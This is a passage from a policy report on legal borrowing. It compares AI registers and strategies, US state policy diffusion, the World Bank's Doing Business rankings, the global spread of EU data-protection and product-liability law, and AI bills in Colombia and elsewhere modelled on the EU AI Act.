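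*No Fate But What We Make* (Schoch, 2026) found nearly the opposite in 37 documents. The American, European and Chinese texts had distinct vocabularies but increasingly shared concepts, particularly on safety and the need for standards. The two studies used different documents and methods. A measure of general meaning tends to bring out common topics, while a measure of neighbouring words brings out differences in emphasis. Neither measure shows whether two laws impose the same duty, and establishing that still requires reading them.

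### What similar registers cannot prove

Public registers of the AI systems that governments use are easier to compare than strategies, because each register has a fixed list of fields. In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) matched these lists to 23 common fields. Every register gave the name of the system and the organisation responsible, and most included a description and the system's stage of development. Only the American register had a field for how to appeal against a decision.

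The average overlap between two registers was 0.53 on the Jaccard index, much higher than for the sources in the school guidance. Chile and Colombia were the most similar pair (0.85), but Mexico and a European database scored almost as high (0.83), so the similarity between Chile and Colombia may not be a sign that neighbours copied each other.

If governments had copied the latest model, registers from around the same time might be more alike. Pairs that started within two years of each other had an average overlap of 0.540, compared with 0.504 for the other pairs. To see whether chance could explain the gap, Das and Guha shuffled the starting years among the registers many times and recalculated it. In about 18% of the shuffles, the gap was at least as large as the real one (p = 0.184), so the real gap is no evidence of convergence.

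This test would miss some kinds of borrowing. If a government carefully copied a five-year-old register, that would count against the idea, because the two starting dates would be far apart. The test also covered so few registers that it could have detected only a large difference.

Das and Guha also explain why a higher score would not have proved borrowing. Any office that lists its AI systems needs to record their names and owners, and the number of ways to describe an AI system is limited. Stronger evidence would be a record that officials had used another government's form, received technical help or belonged to the same professional network. Governments may also use similar forms differently. The American register had the most fields, but on average only about 55% of them were filled in, while some shorter registers were complete.

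### What dates add

Dates can rule out influence in one direction. Of the twelve bills that resemble the Lawyers' Committee's model, four date from 2023, and the committee released its model only in December of that year. The model therefore probably did not shape all twelve, despite the similar wording. More likely, the committee and some of the legislators drew on the same earlier bills. However, Pham and colleagues analysed only the latest version of each bill, so legislators may have added the wording after the model's release.

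The adoption dates of many policies can also show which governments others tend to follow. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, traced 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020. For each policy and year, they took the states that had not yet adopted it and tested whether similar states had adopted it more often than chance would predict.

Their measure runs from −1 to +1. Suppose that 16 states have a policy, and an official looks at the 15 states nearest to home. If five of the 15 have it, that is about what random adoption would produce, and the measure is 0.01. If ten have it, the measure is 0.998. DellaVigna and Kim calculated it separately for states that were near each other, alike in population and economy, alike in how they voted for president, or under the same party's control. They then estimated

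log(P / (1 − P)) = policy's own rate + state's features + Σ βₖ × measureₖ

where P is the probability of adoption in a given year and βₖ shows how well each kind of similarity predicts it.

| States similar in | β, earlier decade | β, 2010s | Yearly chance of adoption in the 2010s, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.36 (1970s) | 0.42 | 7.4% |
| Population and economy | 0.23 (1980s) | 0.20 | 6.0% |
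| Presidential vote | 0.10 (1970s) | 0.48 | 7.8% |
| Party control of the state government | No consistent effect | 0.64 | 9.1% |

The last column shows what happens when the measure rises from 0 to 1, other things being equal. The figure for party control applies to states where one party holds the governorship and both chambers.

Until the 1990s, states mainly followed their neighbours, but since 2000 they have mainly followed states run by the same party. The expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, in the 2010s is a clear example. Republican states had more people who would have benefited, and the federal government paid at least 90% of the cost for newly eligible people, but the early adopters were mostly Democratic states. When Medicaid began in 1966, a state's politics did not affect how soon it joined.

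Adoption has also become faster, but only for policies that reach up to about 20 states. The share of policies that spread to more than 20 states within ten years has not increased. Laws may therefore become more alike among states of the same party while the country as a whole stays divided. The toy model in the section on theories produced the same pattern, with regions instead of parties, when a library favoured a different design in each region.

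The dates alone don't show why states follow each other. To check whether they do so because their voters are similar, DellaVigna and Kim added surveys of voters' views and figures on migration between states. This considerably weakened the effect of location but hardly changed that of party control. States that moved from divided to single-party government provide fairly good evidence of party influence. DellaVigna and Kim found that after 2000, these states became more likely to pass laws that the new ruling party favoured, but no more likely to pass bipartisan ones.

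Texts and dates each provide evidence that the other lacks. DellaVigna and Kim's data contain no wording, so two states' "voter registration by mail" laws count as the same policy even if they differ. The school study has wording but uses only the latest version of each document, so it can't show when a phrase first appeared. The most convincing evidence of copying would be a distinctive phrase or mistake that appears in one text and later in another whose earlier drafts lack it.

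The partisan pattern may not apply to AI guidance. The priorities of the 36 school documents were not significantly related to the party balance in state legislatures, perhaps because education departments wrote them. The sample of state laws ends in 2020, before most AI laws were passed, so it can't show whether AI legislation will follow party lines.

### The World Bank's Doing Business rankings

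Doing Business was an annual World Bank report on how quickly and cheaply firms could deal with regulation in each country. It is the best-documented case of an international organisation trying to change national rules by publishing information about them. The Bank put its first data online in 2002 and published lists of the best and worst performers in 2005. From 2006 it ranked every country in the report. The last edition covered 190 economies.

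In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) used four measures of how hard it is to start a business to test whether countries changed their rules faster once the World Bank ranked them. Their model predicts each measure from its value the year before, a time trend, economic conditions, World Bank loans, and an indicator for the years from 2006 onward.

| Measure | Estimated change from 2006 on, in a given year | Standard error (points) |
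|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital | 0% | 6 |
| Cost | −5% | 3 |
| Number of procedures | −2% | 1 |
| Days needed | −3% | 3 |

Only the effects on cost and procedures are statistically significant, and only at the weakest conventional level (10%). They are small in a single year but would build up, because each year's value depends on the one before. By the model's estimate, about 80% of the previous level carries over, so a yearly effect of −0.0192 on the logarithm of procedures adds up to −0.0192 / (1 − 0.805) ≈ −0.10, or about 9% fewer procedures. For cost, the same calculation gives a fall of about 15%. Doshi and colleagues call the effects modest. The Bank introduced the data, the lists and the rankings in stages, so there was no clean break in 2006 to measure.

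Other evidence suggests that governments were trying to raise their rank. By 2015, more than 50 countries had committees that used the report's indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014 these countries made 2.7 reforms a year on average and rose 11 places, while the others made 1.2 and fell 13. Each reform also gained countries with a committee about 1.0 place, against 0.55 for the others. Countries with committees were probably choosing the reforms that counted most towards their rank. Their governments may have been keener on deregulation anyway, but that would not easily explain why each of their reforms gained them more places.

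Governments worried that investors were watching, and an experiment suggests they had reason to. Doshi and colleagues gave 150 American investment professionals the same economic facts about an unnamed country. Those told that it ranked 30th were more willing to recommend investing there than those told that it ranked 130th, by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. The professionals had only a few facts, so the ranking probably mattered more than it would in a real decision.

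Counts of reforms tend to exaggerate what the Doing Business report achieved. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, the report's editions from 2010 to 2020 tracked 2,960 improvements in 184 economies. Some of these would have happened without the report. The Bank also used the indicators in 676 of its own projects and in about 64% of its country strategies, so governments heard the same message from an organisation that lent them money. This makes it as hard to separate the ranking's influence from the lender's as it is to separate the OECD toolkit's influence from that of the donors who support it.

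A higher rank didn't always mean better conditions for firms. Doshi and colleagues cite a comparison of the index with surveys of firms, which found that some companies in badly ranked countries got construction permits faster than companies in well-ranked ones. The index mostly scored rules on paper, which gave governments a clear incentive for isomorphic mimicry, since they could improve their scores by rewriting the rules while their officials carried on as before.

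In January 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, said that it had manipulated the rankings to harm Chile's socialist government, and then retracted the claim. Sandefur and Wadhwa, in *Chart of the Week #3*, thought the accusation probably wasn't credible but did not trust the index either. A review in 2020 found irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. In September 2021 an inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale concluded that senior managers had pressed staff to improve China's position, and the Bank stopped publishing the rankings.

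A ranking pushes every country in the same direction because fewer days and lower costs always count as better. A library of examples may show a ministry three ways to regulate automated hiring without implying that one is best. Investors, voters and journalists can also see a country's position in a ranking and embarrass its government, whereas an official can search a library without anyone else knowing.

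The years from 2002 to 2004 come closest to a direct comparison, because the Bank was publishing its data but had not yet listed the best or worst performers. If rules changed faster after the full ranking, as they seem to have done for cost and procedures, publishing information alone did less than publishing it with a rank. A library should therefore have a weaker effect on convergence than Doing Business had. Governments should also have less reason to interfere with a library's contents, since they would have no rank to defend.

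The OECD does not score countries, but anyone with several completed questionnaires from its toolkit could easily rank the countries by counting the answers. If a donor or a newspaper did so, ministries would have a reason to tick "Yes / Implemented" as often as they could.

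## European data-protection and product-liability law copied abroad

Governments have borrowed European privacy law for more than 40 years, long enough to see how the copied laws have turned out. Sweden passed the first national data-protection law in 1973, and 172 countries had one by March 2025, according to *172 countries with data privacy laws* by Graham Greenleaf, an Australian legal scholar who has counted these laws since 2011. An average of 3.3 countries a year have passed their first such law, rising to 5.4 a year since 2020. Djibouti, The Gambia and Burundi have passed laws since that count, according to the news site MyJoyOnline.

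Other counts are lower. *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, by Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, updated the directory of a professional association for privacy specialists after several countries legislated in late 2024. Part of the gap may be laws that have been passed but are not yet in effect.

### How European the copies are

A privacy law in Asia or Africa might resemble EU law without being based on it, because several international texts contain the same basic principles. The OECD issued privacy guidelines in 1980, and the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty, Convention 108, in 1981. The EU's first general text, the Data Protection Directive, followed in 1995, and the GDPR replaced it in 2018. To tell these sources apart, Greenleaf in 2012 listed ten features that were in the Directive but in neither of the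 older texts, and looked for them in 33 of the 39 national laws that then existed outside Europe.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) reports that 19 of the 33 laws had at least seven of the ten features, and 13 had at least nine. Limits on sending personal data abroad appeared in 28. A drafter who had read only the OECD guidelines would have been unlikely to include nine of the ten. The test is imperfect because a 2001 protocol added some of the ten to Convention 108. The result also depends on the threshold. *The European model*, published by the French data-protection authority, CNIL, cites Greenleaf's 2012 research as showing that 32 of the 39 laws were very similar to the Directive.

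The GDPR has had a similar influence. *Now 157 Countries* (Greenleaf, 2022) reports that twelve countries passed their first data-protection law in 2021 and early 2022, and that most of these laws drew heavily on the GDPR. By 2023, Greenleaf saw significant GDPR influence in up to 67 countries outside Europe (Swift, 2023, *The GDPR resonates globally, perhaps even more outside Europe than in it*). However, he says in MLex's *Once a global rarity, data protection laws 'becoming ubiquitous,' new research shows* that countries choose different parts of the GDPR to copy.

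The most detailed comparison, by Cottier and Greenleaf (2022) in *Data Protection*, checked 35 African laws for 38 standard features. Some of these features date from 1981, and others were new in the GDPR. The last column below shows the chance that two of the 35 laws agree on a feature, calculated as for the Brazilian towns.

| Feature | Laws that have it | Chance that two laws agree |
|---|---|---|
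| Right to have data corrected | 35 | 100% |
| Right to see one's data | 34 | 94% |
| Reasonable security | 33 | 89% |
| Limited, lawful and fair collection | 32 | 84% |
| Duty to report data breaches | 17 | 50% |

The first four features go back to 1981, and nearly every country has them. The duty to report breaches is newer, and about half of African laws include it. The spread of this European rule has so far made the laws less alike, as happened with the reminder letters in Brazil. GDPR features appear mostly in countries with recent laws, such as Kenya and Rwanda, or recently updated ones, such as Benin and Cape Verde. The laws may become more alike as other countries update theirs. Greenleaf concludes in *Global data privacy laws 2025* that revisions now matter more than first-time laws.

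The duty to report data breaches also began outside Europe, in a Californian law of 2003, and reached Africa through European drafts. Cottier and Greenleaf found that the few non-European standards in African laws all arrived this way.

Some of the borrowing was word for word. Article 28 of Senegal's law lets officials link data files only if this causes no discrimination and does not reduce anyone's rights. The same French sentence appears in the laws of Algeria, Benin, Burkina Faso, Congo-Brazzaville, Gabon, Guinea and Mauritania. Cottier and Greenleaf list special rules on linking files among the few distinctively African features, so these countries probably did not take the sentence from the GDPR. They could have copied it from each other, helped by a common language and a network of French-speaking regulators. Senegal's law also influenced the regional rules for West Africa, which influenced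 the African Union's data-protection treaty of 2014. A ministry looking to the African treaty for a local alternative would therefore still find a largely European text.

### Market access, a treaty and donors

Governments copied European rules for at least three reasons, and many had more than one. The first is the prospect of an adequacy decision from the EU. By mid-2022, 157 countries had data-protection laws, and the Commission had recognised 14 jurisdictions as adequate, including Argentina, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Uruguay but none in Africa. *Comparing African Data Privacy Laws* (Greenleaf and Cottier, 2020) called the EU's influence on the continent indirect, because no African country had met the adequacy test under either the Directive or the GDPR.

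The hope of an adequacy decision can explain only part of the copying in Africa. The GDPR's reach over foreign firms also matters, and governments care how their country looks to business. Boshe and Goberna Caride's *Is the Brussels Effect Creating a New Legal Order* quotes the 2018 report of Mauritius's data-protection office, which linked respect for the GDPR to the island's reputation as a safe and democratic country. In a 2018 Kenyan court case, one party argued that Kenyans were at risk because they did not meet the GDPR's requirements. A year later Kenya passed an act that closely resembles the GDPR in structure and content. Nigeria went further. Its implementing rules made the GDPR and European courts' interpretation of it persuasive on matters the Nigerian rules did not cover, so European judges can influence Nigerian law without any further decision in Nigeria.

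Powerful countries have more choice about how much European law to copy. The United States has no general federal privacy law, but it negotiated two special data-transfer agreements with the EU, in 2000 and 2016. The EU's highest court struck down both, in 2015 and 2020, because American protection was not equivalent to the EU's. The first agreement still influenced American companies, 4,500 of which had publicly accepted its principles by 2015. China copied selectively. Siegmann and Anderljung find European ideas in its 2017 cybersecurity law and note that the European Commission helped to fund the policy process. But China's 2021 privacy law leaves the social credit system and the state's use of facial recognition in place.

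The second channel is Convention 108. Any country can apply to join, but existing parties must agree, and new members cannot opt out of individual provisions. Veriv Africa's *Copy-Paste or Craft Anew* lists five African members, which ratified between 2016 and 2019: Mauritius, Senegal, Tunisia, Cape Verde and Morocco. *The Globalization of Convention 108* presents the updated version, Convention 108+, as easier to import than the GDPR, and suggests that joining and properly enforcing it may be enough for an adequacy decision. Because the treaty is older than the Directive, some scholars say the spread of these rules should be called a "Strasbourg effect", after the Council of Europe's seat. By 2018, all 126 data-protection laws worldwide shared the treaty's ten core elements.

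The third channel is donor-funded model laws. The EU funded projects in which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, helped regional organisations in Africa and the Caribbean draft such laws. These laws most closely resemble today's AI libraries and templates, because the drafters intended ministries to adapt the text.

### From a model law to Zimbabwe's statute

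A non-binding model data-protection law for the 16 members of the Southern African Development Community (SADC) was in draft in March 2011, and SADC adopted a version in 2012. West African governments had agreed on a binding data-protection act in 2010, and 11 of the 15 West African members had laws by 2020. In *Continuing and Emerging Issues for Data Protection Authorities*, the press-freedom group MISA counts at least 12 SADC members with laws by 2023, but it also names five without one, which leaves 11. The binding and voluntary texts thus had similar results after about a decade.

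Neither text explains all of these laws. At least four of the West African countries (Cape Verde, Burkina Faso, Senegal and Benin) had passed laws before 2010, and in southern Africa Mauritius had a law by 2004 and Lesotho by 2011. MISA says, however, that the model informed most of the region's laws, and the ITU's records show how this worked in individual countries.

In 2013, ITU experts visited three countries twice each to help turn the model into national law.

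| Country | Draft or training from the ITU project | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | March and July 2013 | Act in December 2021, implementing regulations in September 2024 |
| Zambia | May and August 2013 | Act in 2021 |
| Namibia | By July 2013 | Still a draft in 2023 |

Three neighbouring countries received similar help within a few months of each other. Two took eight years to pass a law and the third had not passed one after ten, so the lack of a template can't have been the main obstacle in any of them.

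Zimbabwe's preparations are the best documented. ITU's *Overview of Data Protection Bill* (2013) describes a sensible method: the drafters researched international texts, put the best practices into the model law, and then assessed conditions in Zimbabwe before adapting it. ITU's *National Assessment on Data Protection* (2013) found no dedicated law, perhaps because there were few reported concerns about intrusion or theft of data, but still recommended adopting the model with the necessary amendments. The lack of complaints may not have meant much, since people had no data-protection authority to complain to, but the demand for the law does not seem to have come from the public.

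Zimbabwe's *Cyber and Data Protection Act* (2021) clearly descends from the model. The last three chapters of the 2011 draft, published in ITU's *Establishment of Harmonized Policies for the ICT Market in the ACP*, deal with data transfers abroad, codes of conduct and whistleblowing. Parts VII to IX of the Act cover the same subjects in the same order. The whistleblowing part is particularly good evidence, because neither the Directive nor the GDPR has a chapter on it.

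*The Cyber and Data Protection Act of Zimbabwe* (Mutiro and Saki, 2024) compares the Act feature by feature with the model law, the African Union treaty and the GDPR. In its table, the Act has 20 of the 21 listed features found in the model law, and lacks only the authority's power to make decisions and impose sanctions, including fines. The table also shows no way for people to enforce their privacy rights in court, although the 2011 draft had a chapter on this. The Act has at least five features that the model law lacks, and three of them are among the GDPR's newest, such as applying the law to some firms outside the country.

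Zimbabwe's lawmakers updated the model law's text but dropped its main means of enforcement, the fines. The Act would still score 20 out of 21, or 95%, for similarity to the model law, and that score would not show that the fines were missing. Lawmakers also changed the law's purpose. The Act's stated object is to increase cybersecurity, and Mutiro and Saki argue that its provisions focus more on this than on data protection.

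Even less can be traced to the Caribbean project. From early 2011 it offered to help countries turn its model texts into law. *National transposition*, a page by Saint Vincent and the Grenadines' Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names eight countries that asked for help and says the texts need to be customised in each case. By 2016, four of the eight had comprehensive data-protection laws, according to Boshe and Goberna Caride's list: Saint Vincent (2003), Saint Lucia and Trinidad and Tobago (both 2011), and the Dominican Republic (2013). The help probably came too late to influence more than one or two of these.

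Two more models have since appeared. ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, has recommended bringing the laws of six Caribbean countries into line with standards such as the GDPR. The Commonwealth, an association of mostly former British territories, has its own model provisions, which Privacy Laws & Business' *Commonwealth model data protection provisions* calls a practical template. Collins (2025), in *Can the Commonwealth Model Provisions on Data Protection (“CMP”) drive harmonisation*, points out that the hope of harmonisation rests on the assumptions that countries will implement the laws they pass and that this will make their rules compatible. The region's experience with earlier laws already makes the first assumption doubtful.

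### Regulators after the law has passed

Trinidad and Tobago put parts of its 2011 data-protection act into effect, but years later it still had no data-protection office or commissioner, according to Trinidad and Tobago Newsday's *What's happening with regional data protection legislation*. By then the government was amending the act with provisions from the GDPR. Trinidad and Tobago Newsday's *The case for Caribbean data protection regulations* reports that most Caribbean nations have no capacity to enforce their data-protection laws. Madagascar passed its data-protection law at the end of 2014 but did not set up its authority until August 2022.

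Some governments avoid the delay of setting up a data-protection authority by giving the job to an existing regulator. Zimbabwe chose its telecoms regulator, POTRAZ, and an official there told MISA that a separate authority would have been costly and slow to set up. Eswatini chose its communications commission. An existing regulator already has an office and staff, but the government may already control it.

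| Country and law | Who enforces it | Government influence |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 2013 | A dedicated Information Regulator | Money comes through the justice ministry, which the regulator also supervises |
| Botswana, 2018 | A dedicated commission | The minister appoints the commissioner and can give directions |
| Zimbabwe, 2021 | The telecoms regulator | The minister can tell its board to reverse decisions |
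| Eswatini, 2022 | The communications commission | The minister appoints the commission |

South Africa has the strongest record of the four. Its regulator received 895 complaints in the 2022–23 financial year and resolved 616, or 69%. In 2022 it publicly demanded details from the credit bureau TransUnion, which had admitted that a data breach affected at least three million customers. MISA commends the regulator for this but notes that it never disclosed the outcome.

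In Zimbabwe, voters received personalised campaign messages from the ruling party on their phones in 2018 and again before the 2023 election. After the Act came into force, MISA asked POTRAZ, the data-protection authority, to investigate how the party had got voters' numbers, and says it received no reply. MISA is an interested party because it made the complaint. But a data-protection authority is supposed to investigate the use of voters' data for a campaign without their knowledge, and this complaint was about the ruling party.

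Differences in money and training don't fully explain these records. South Africa's statute also gave its regulator more independence from ministers than Zimbabwe's did, and governments chose those provisions when they adapted the European text. The transplant research suggested that adaptation helps a borrowed law work, but a government can also use it to keep the law from binding the state. A model law should therefore state which provisions depend on each other, so that legislators and journalists can see what a national version has left out. For data protection, these would include at least an independent authority, its power to impose fines, and a person's right to go to court.

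### Similar laws and closed borders

Governments that want similar data-protection laws often hope that data will then flow freely among them. Copying EU law can work against this because it includes restrictions on transfers, so each country that adopts it has to decide which others are safe to send data to.

In 2022, Botswana's minister issued an order listing 45 approved destinations for personal data. According to MISA, the list covered members of the EU and the Council of Europe, along with Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Uruguay, South Korea and Argentina. The only African countries were Kenya and South Africa. The order names 13 of the 14 jurisdictions with an EU adequacy decision, all except Canada. Those 13, the EU's 27 members, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and the two African countries add up to exactly 45, so the minister seems to have borrowed the EU's own list. The order left out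 Mauritius, Lesotho and Zambia, which also had data-protection laws.

If each of SADC's 16 members had to judge the laws of the other 15, they would need 240 decisions. The model law was meant to prevent this by distinguishing members that had adopted it from other countries, and Eswatini's law follows it. But the model law does not make clear whether a country must adopt all of it or only part, and MISA expects interpretations to differ. MISA has proposed a binding regional treaty with one authority to assess all national laws. Without something like it, members could have very similar laws and still block data transfers to each other.

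### Whether copying was worth it

Supporters of copying European data-protection law make three main arguments. The first is that foreign trade in services depends on moving data, and firms that comply with one European-style law can more easily comply with another. CEPA, a think tank that tracks the GDPR's spread, says countries adopted such rules partly to keep data flowing with Europe and partly because they share its concerns. The second argument, made by ECLAC, is that aligned laws would protect individual rights and help governments offer online services. The third is that officials who start from an existing text can learn from the decisions and guidance European regulators have already produced.

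The argument about rights is probably the strongest. Trade benefits have been uneven, since an adequacy decision requires more than the right wording and few countries have one. But a right to see and correct their records can help people even if their country's exports never grow.

Boshe and Goberna Caride question how well a right centred on the individual fits African societies in which families and communities look after people's rights. The African Union's treaty requires members to recognise the rights of local communities alongside data protection, and it favours settling disputes through mediation. Boshe and Goberna Caride found the community requirement in none of the national laws. Ajuna's *Beyond the GDPR* (2025) also criticises the European model from the perspective of African collective values. Greenleaf and Cottier see less conflict and attribute the African laws mainly to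 urbanisation and globalisation, which would create a need for privacy rules in any culture.

Countries can also develop such rights for their own reasons, as some in Latin America did. Families there needed official files to search for people whom military regimes had made disappear. Between 1985 and 1988, years before the EU's Directive, Guatemala, Nicaragua and Brazil put a right called *habeas data* into their constitutions. It let people see their data and have it corrected, and citizens could enforce it directly in court without waiting for a new regulator. When drafting its Act, Zimbabwe could have learned more from *habeas data* than from another version of the European text.

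Copied laws also need updating. Mauritius passed a law in 2004 and rewrote it in 2017 to match the GDPR, and about eight African states have revised or are revising their pre-GDPR laws for the same reason. The southern African model law also became outdated, and SADC's *41st Summit Brochure* mentions plans to review it and align it with current practice, including the EU's. Cottier and Greenleaf were struck by how many African countries still require organisations to notify the authority, or get its permission, before processing personal data, a system they call cumbersome and outdated. The GDPR dropped the general duty to notify, and processing the forms is hardest for regulators with few staff. The Commission has now proposed significant reforms of the GDPR, according to IAPP's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*.

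### A short directive without market pressure

It is hard to judge from data protection how much influence a legal text has by itself, because the EU's market and money also encouraged other countries to copy its law. The Product Liability Directive of 1985, which makes producers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they were not careless, is a better test. The EU did not reward foreign governments for copying it, and exporters could sell in Europe whatever their home country's liability law.

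Siegmann and Anderljung name 15 places, all outside the EU at the time, that used the EU's Product Liability Directive as a blueprint. Iceland, Liechtenstein, Malta, Norway and Switzerland, which trade heavily with the EU, adopted it at about the same time as the member states. Australia followed in 1992, China in 1993, Taiwan in 1994, Japan in 1995, Malaysia and Indonesia in 1999, and South Korea in 2000. Russia, Israel and the Canadian province of Quebec also used it.

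Siegmann and Anderljung give two reasons why governments preferred the European Product Liability Directive to American liability law. First, American claims were more frequent, attracted more publicity and won larger awards, so importing the American system looked expensive. Second, the Directive was shorter and easier to understand than American law, which varied from state to state, and it was available in 20 languages. The legal scholar Mathias Reimann, whom they cite, suspects that foreign drafters may have adopted whatever they understood.

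These reasons are hard to separate. A country that copied the Directive might have liked its brevity, or the smaller sums consumers would win under it. Business groups would certainly have preferred the European version. But the long delays suggest that no outside pressure forced these governments to act, and countries with very different legal systems adopted the same short text.

The copies seem to have had little effect in court. Even in the EU, the Commission knew of barely a hundred decisions under the Directive by 2001, after 15 years, because injured consumers usually sued under older national law. Siegmann and Anderljung found scarce evidence of lawsuits in the countries that copied it. The Commission has treated the small number of cases as a success, which it could be if firms made safer products to avoid claims. A 2021 review of liability research found only limited and inconclusive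 evidence that firms do this. Other countries copied the European model more than its rivals, but nobody can show that it made products safer outside Europe.

The Directive's success is partly good news for designers of templates. A short text that drafters can read in their own language can spread without subsidies or trade incentives, and a library could help by offering plain summaries and translations. But the qualities that made the Directive easy to adopt, including its modest cost to business, may also be why it changed so little. If the most popular entry in a library is the one that requires the least of firms and regulators, the OECD cannot judge the benefits by counting adoptions.

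The EU's adequacy decisions gave governments a lasting reason to copy its data-protection law and keep their versions up to date. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that the proposed AI Act had no such mechanism, and the final Act has none either. They expected AI liability rules to spread most easily to countries that had already copied the 1985 Product Liability Directive. The EU has since adopted a new version that explicitly covers software, so those countries now have to decide whether to copy that too.

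## National AI laws and bills drawn from the EU AI Act

Several governments have borrowed from the EU AI Act with no prospect of anything like an adequacy decision, and some did so before most of the Act applied in Europe. Colombia's drafters left a record of what they had read, which is the closest thing to direct evidence on whether libraries of foreign examples influence AI laws.

### Six countries beside the European original

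| Law or bill | How it sorts AI | Bans | Main duties | Authority | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Banned, high-risk, transparency duties only, the rest | Nine practices | Mostly on providers; deployers answer for how they use a system | National authorities and the Commission | In force since 2024, applying in stages |
| Colombia, Bill 025 of 2026 | Four levels, as in the EU | Manipulation, social scoring, most live facial recognition | Risk and impact assessments, transparency, human oversight, monitoring | Science ministry | Before the House of Representatives in August 2026 |
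| Kenya and Ethiopia, bills | By risk, as in the EU | Systems with unacceptable risks | Requirements for systems with lower risks | In Kenya, an AI Commissioner and an advisory committee | Before parliament in June 2026 |
| Brazil, Bill 2338 of 2023 | Excessive, high and other risk | Excessive-risk uses, such as social scoring | Assessments, plus rights for the people affected | A network of regulators led by the data-protection authority | Senate approval in December 2024, then to the lower house |
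| South Korea, AI Basic Act | One class of "high-impact" AI | None | Risk management, human oversight, labels on AI-generated content | Science ministry | In force since January 2026 |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | No tiers | None | Firms should cooperate with government policy | A cabinet headquarters under the prime minister | In force since 2025 |

Deployers are the companies and public bodies that use an AI system rather than develop or sell it. The levels and bans given for Colombia come from the earlier Bill 43 of 2025. Adolfo Gómez, a lawyer quoted in Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026), says that Bill 025 largely repeats the articles of Bill 43.

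Colombia, Kenya, Ethiopia and Brazil follow the EU in banning a few uses of AI, regulating risky ones and leaving most others alone. The legal scholar Marco Almada notes that Brazil's bill takes its framework from the EU and tries to strengthen protection of fundamental rights. In *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (2025), he adds that South Korea and Japan concentrated on innovation and avoided the Act's stricter requirements. Some commentators still describe both countries' laws as influenced by the EU, but Almada thinks it is too early to tell.

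Penalties differ far more than risk levels. The EU's maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7% of turnover, while Brazil's Senate chose 50 million reais (about 8 million euros) or 2%. South Korea's highest fine is 30 million won, less than 20,000 euros, and its government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. Japan's act contains no fines. The Colombian text of 2025 provided for fines, temporary suspension and the closure of systems after serious violations, but regulators were to prefer teaching and correction to punishment. A comparison of risk levels alone would make Brazil and Colombia look very close to the EU.

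### What Colombia's drafters read

In May 2025 two Colombian ministers filed a general AI bill with an explanatory memorandum, published by the science ministry, MinCiencias, as *Por medio del cual se regula la inteligencia artificial en Colombia* (2025). The ministers call the EU AI Act an important reference and describe the bill's risk levels as an adaptation of it. They also borrowed two measures from Europe, a public register of high-risk systems and assessments of a system's impact on fundamental rights.

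Their second model was Chile's AI bill of May 2024, which they call a key reference for Latin America, partly because it is already in line with European rules but adapted to the region. A Colombian official who chose the Chilean text as a local example would therefore have been reading the EU's design second-hand, as would a reader of the Latin American model law.

The ministers also summarise the rules or bills of twelve foreign countries. Nine are in Latin America, and the others are the United States, the United Kingdom and China. So the drafters looked widely, though mostly at their own region, without software that put neighbouring countries first.

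The bibliography shows where some of this came from. Its 30 entries include:

- the European Commission's web page on the AI Act
- a summary of the Act by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI
- a survey of AI regulation in Latin America by the digital-rights group Access Now
- a list of AI rules kept on a blog by the Colombian scholar Juan David Gutiérrez
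- UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and an OECD report on AI in Latin American governments
- an IBM page on AI ethics

The drafters of Colombia's bill did not cite the OECD's policy database. This is surprising, because by 2022 Colombia was one of the ten governments that had reported most to it. The drafters may have consulted the database without saying so. The OECD's influence is visible mainly through its AI principles, which the memorandum discusses at length.

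Two of the cited works, the Access Now survey and Gutiérrez's list, are curated collections in a loose sense. The drafters used the list for the history of Colombia's bills. The survey probably helped them with neighbouring countries, though the memorandum does not show how. They relied at least partly on an unofficial guide for the European text. The first footnote credits the European Commission with a page that is on the Future of Life Institute's website. The drafters retrieved it on 17 July 2024, five days after the EU published the final Act.

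At least three of the twelve country summaries were wrong or out of date. Two described Peru's 2023 law and the British government's "pro-innovation" policy paper as bills. The summary of American policy described President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump had revoked in January 2025, more than three months before the ministers filed their bill.

A well-kept library could have prevented these mistakes by recording whether each policy is a draft, in force or withdrawn, but it would probably not have changed the choice of the EU AI Act as a model. When Colombia's ministries for information technology and for science presented their draft to members of Congress in March 2025, they said that the country could not fall short of what was being established internationally (MinTIC y MinCiencias, 2025). That is closer to emulation than to learning, since the ministries did not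 refer to any results. The EU's high-risk rules did not yet apply to anyone, so there were no results to learn from.

The ministries also said that the draft drew on many bills already before Congress, so some of the European content may have come through earlier Colombian bills. Análisis Urbano, a Colombian news site, reported that the May bill incorporated standards from Brazil and Argentina as well as Chile.

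The only clear reference to a curated library of AI rules came later and from outside the government. In March 2026 the Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor, a working group of people from several sectors, sent Congress *Intervención ciudadana colectiva* (2026), a submission on Bill 43. It directed legislators to a database of Latin American AI rules at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá. The bill had been in Congress for eight months by then, and it lapsed less than three months later.

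The evidence for European influence is weaker in the other five countries, where it is mostly the similarity of the texts. Colombia's record is a single case, and bibliographies leave things out, but it suggests that drafters turn to the EU Act first, through whatever summary is easy to find, and use collections of other countries' rules for background.

### How the Colombian text changed

Bill 43 replaced the May bill in July 2025. In December the legislators responsible for it published their report, Gaceta del Congreso's *Informe de ponencia positiva para primer debate* (2025). They are partly right when they write that the bill's four risk levels adopt the standards of the European regulation, and also when they praise the bill in the conclusion for following the best international practice without copying foreign models that do not fit Colombia.

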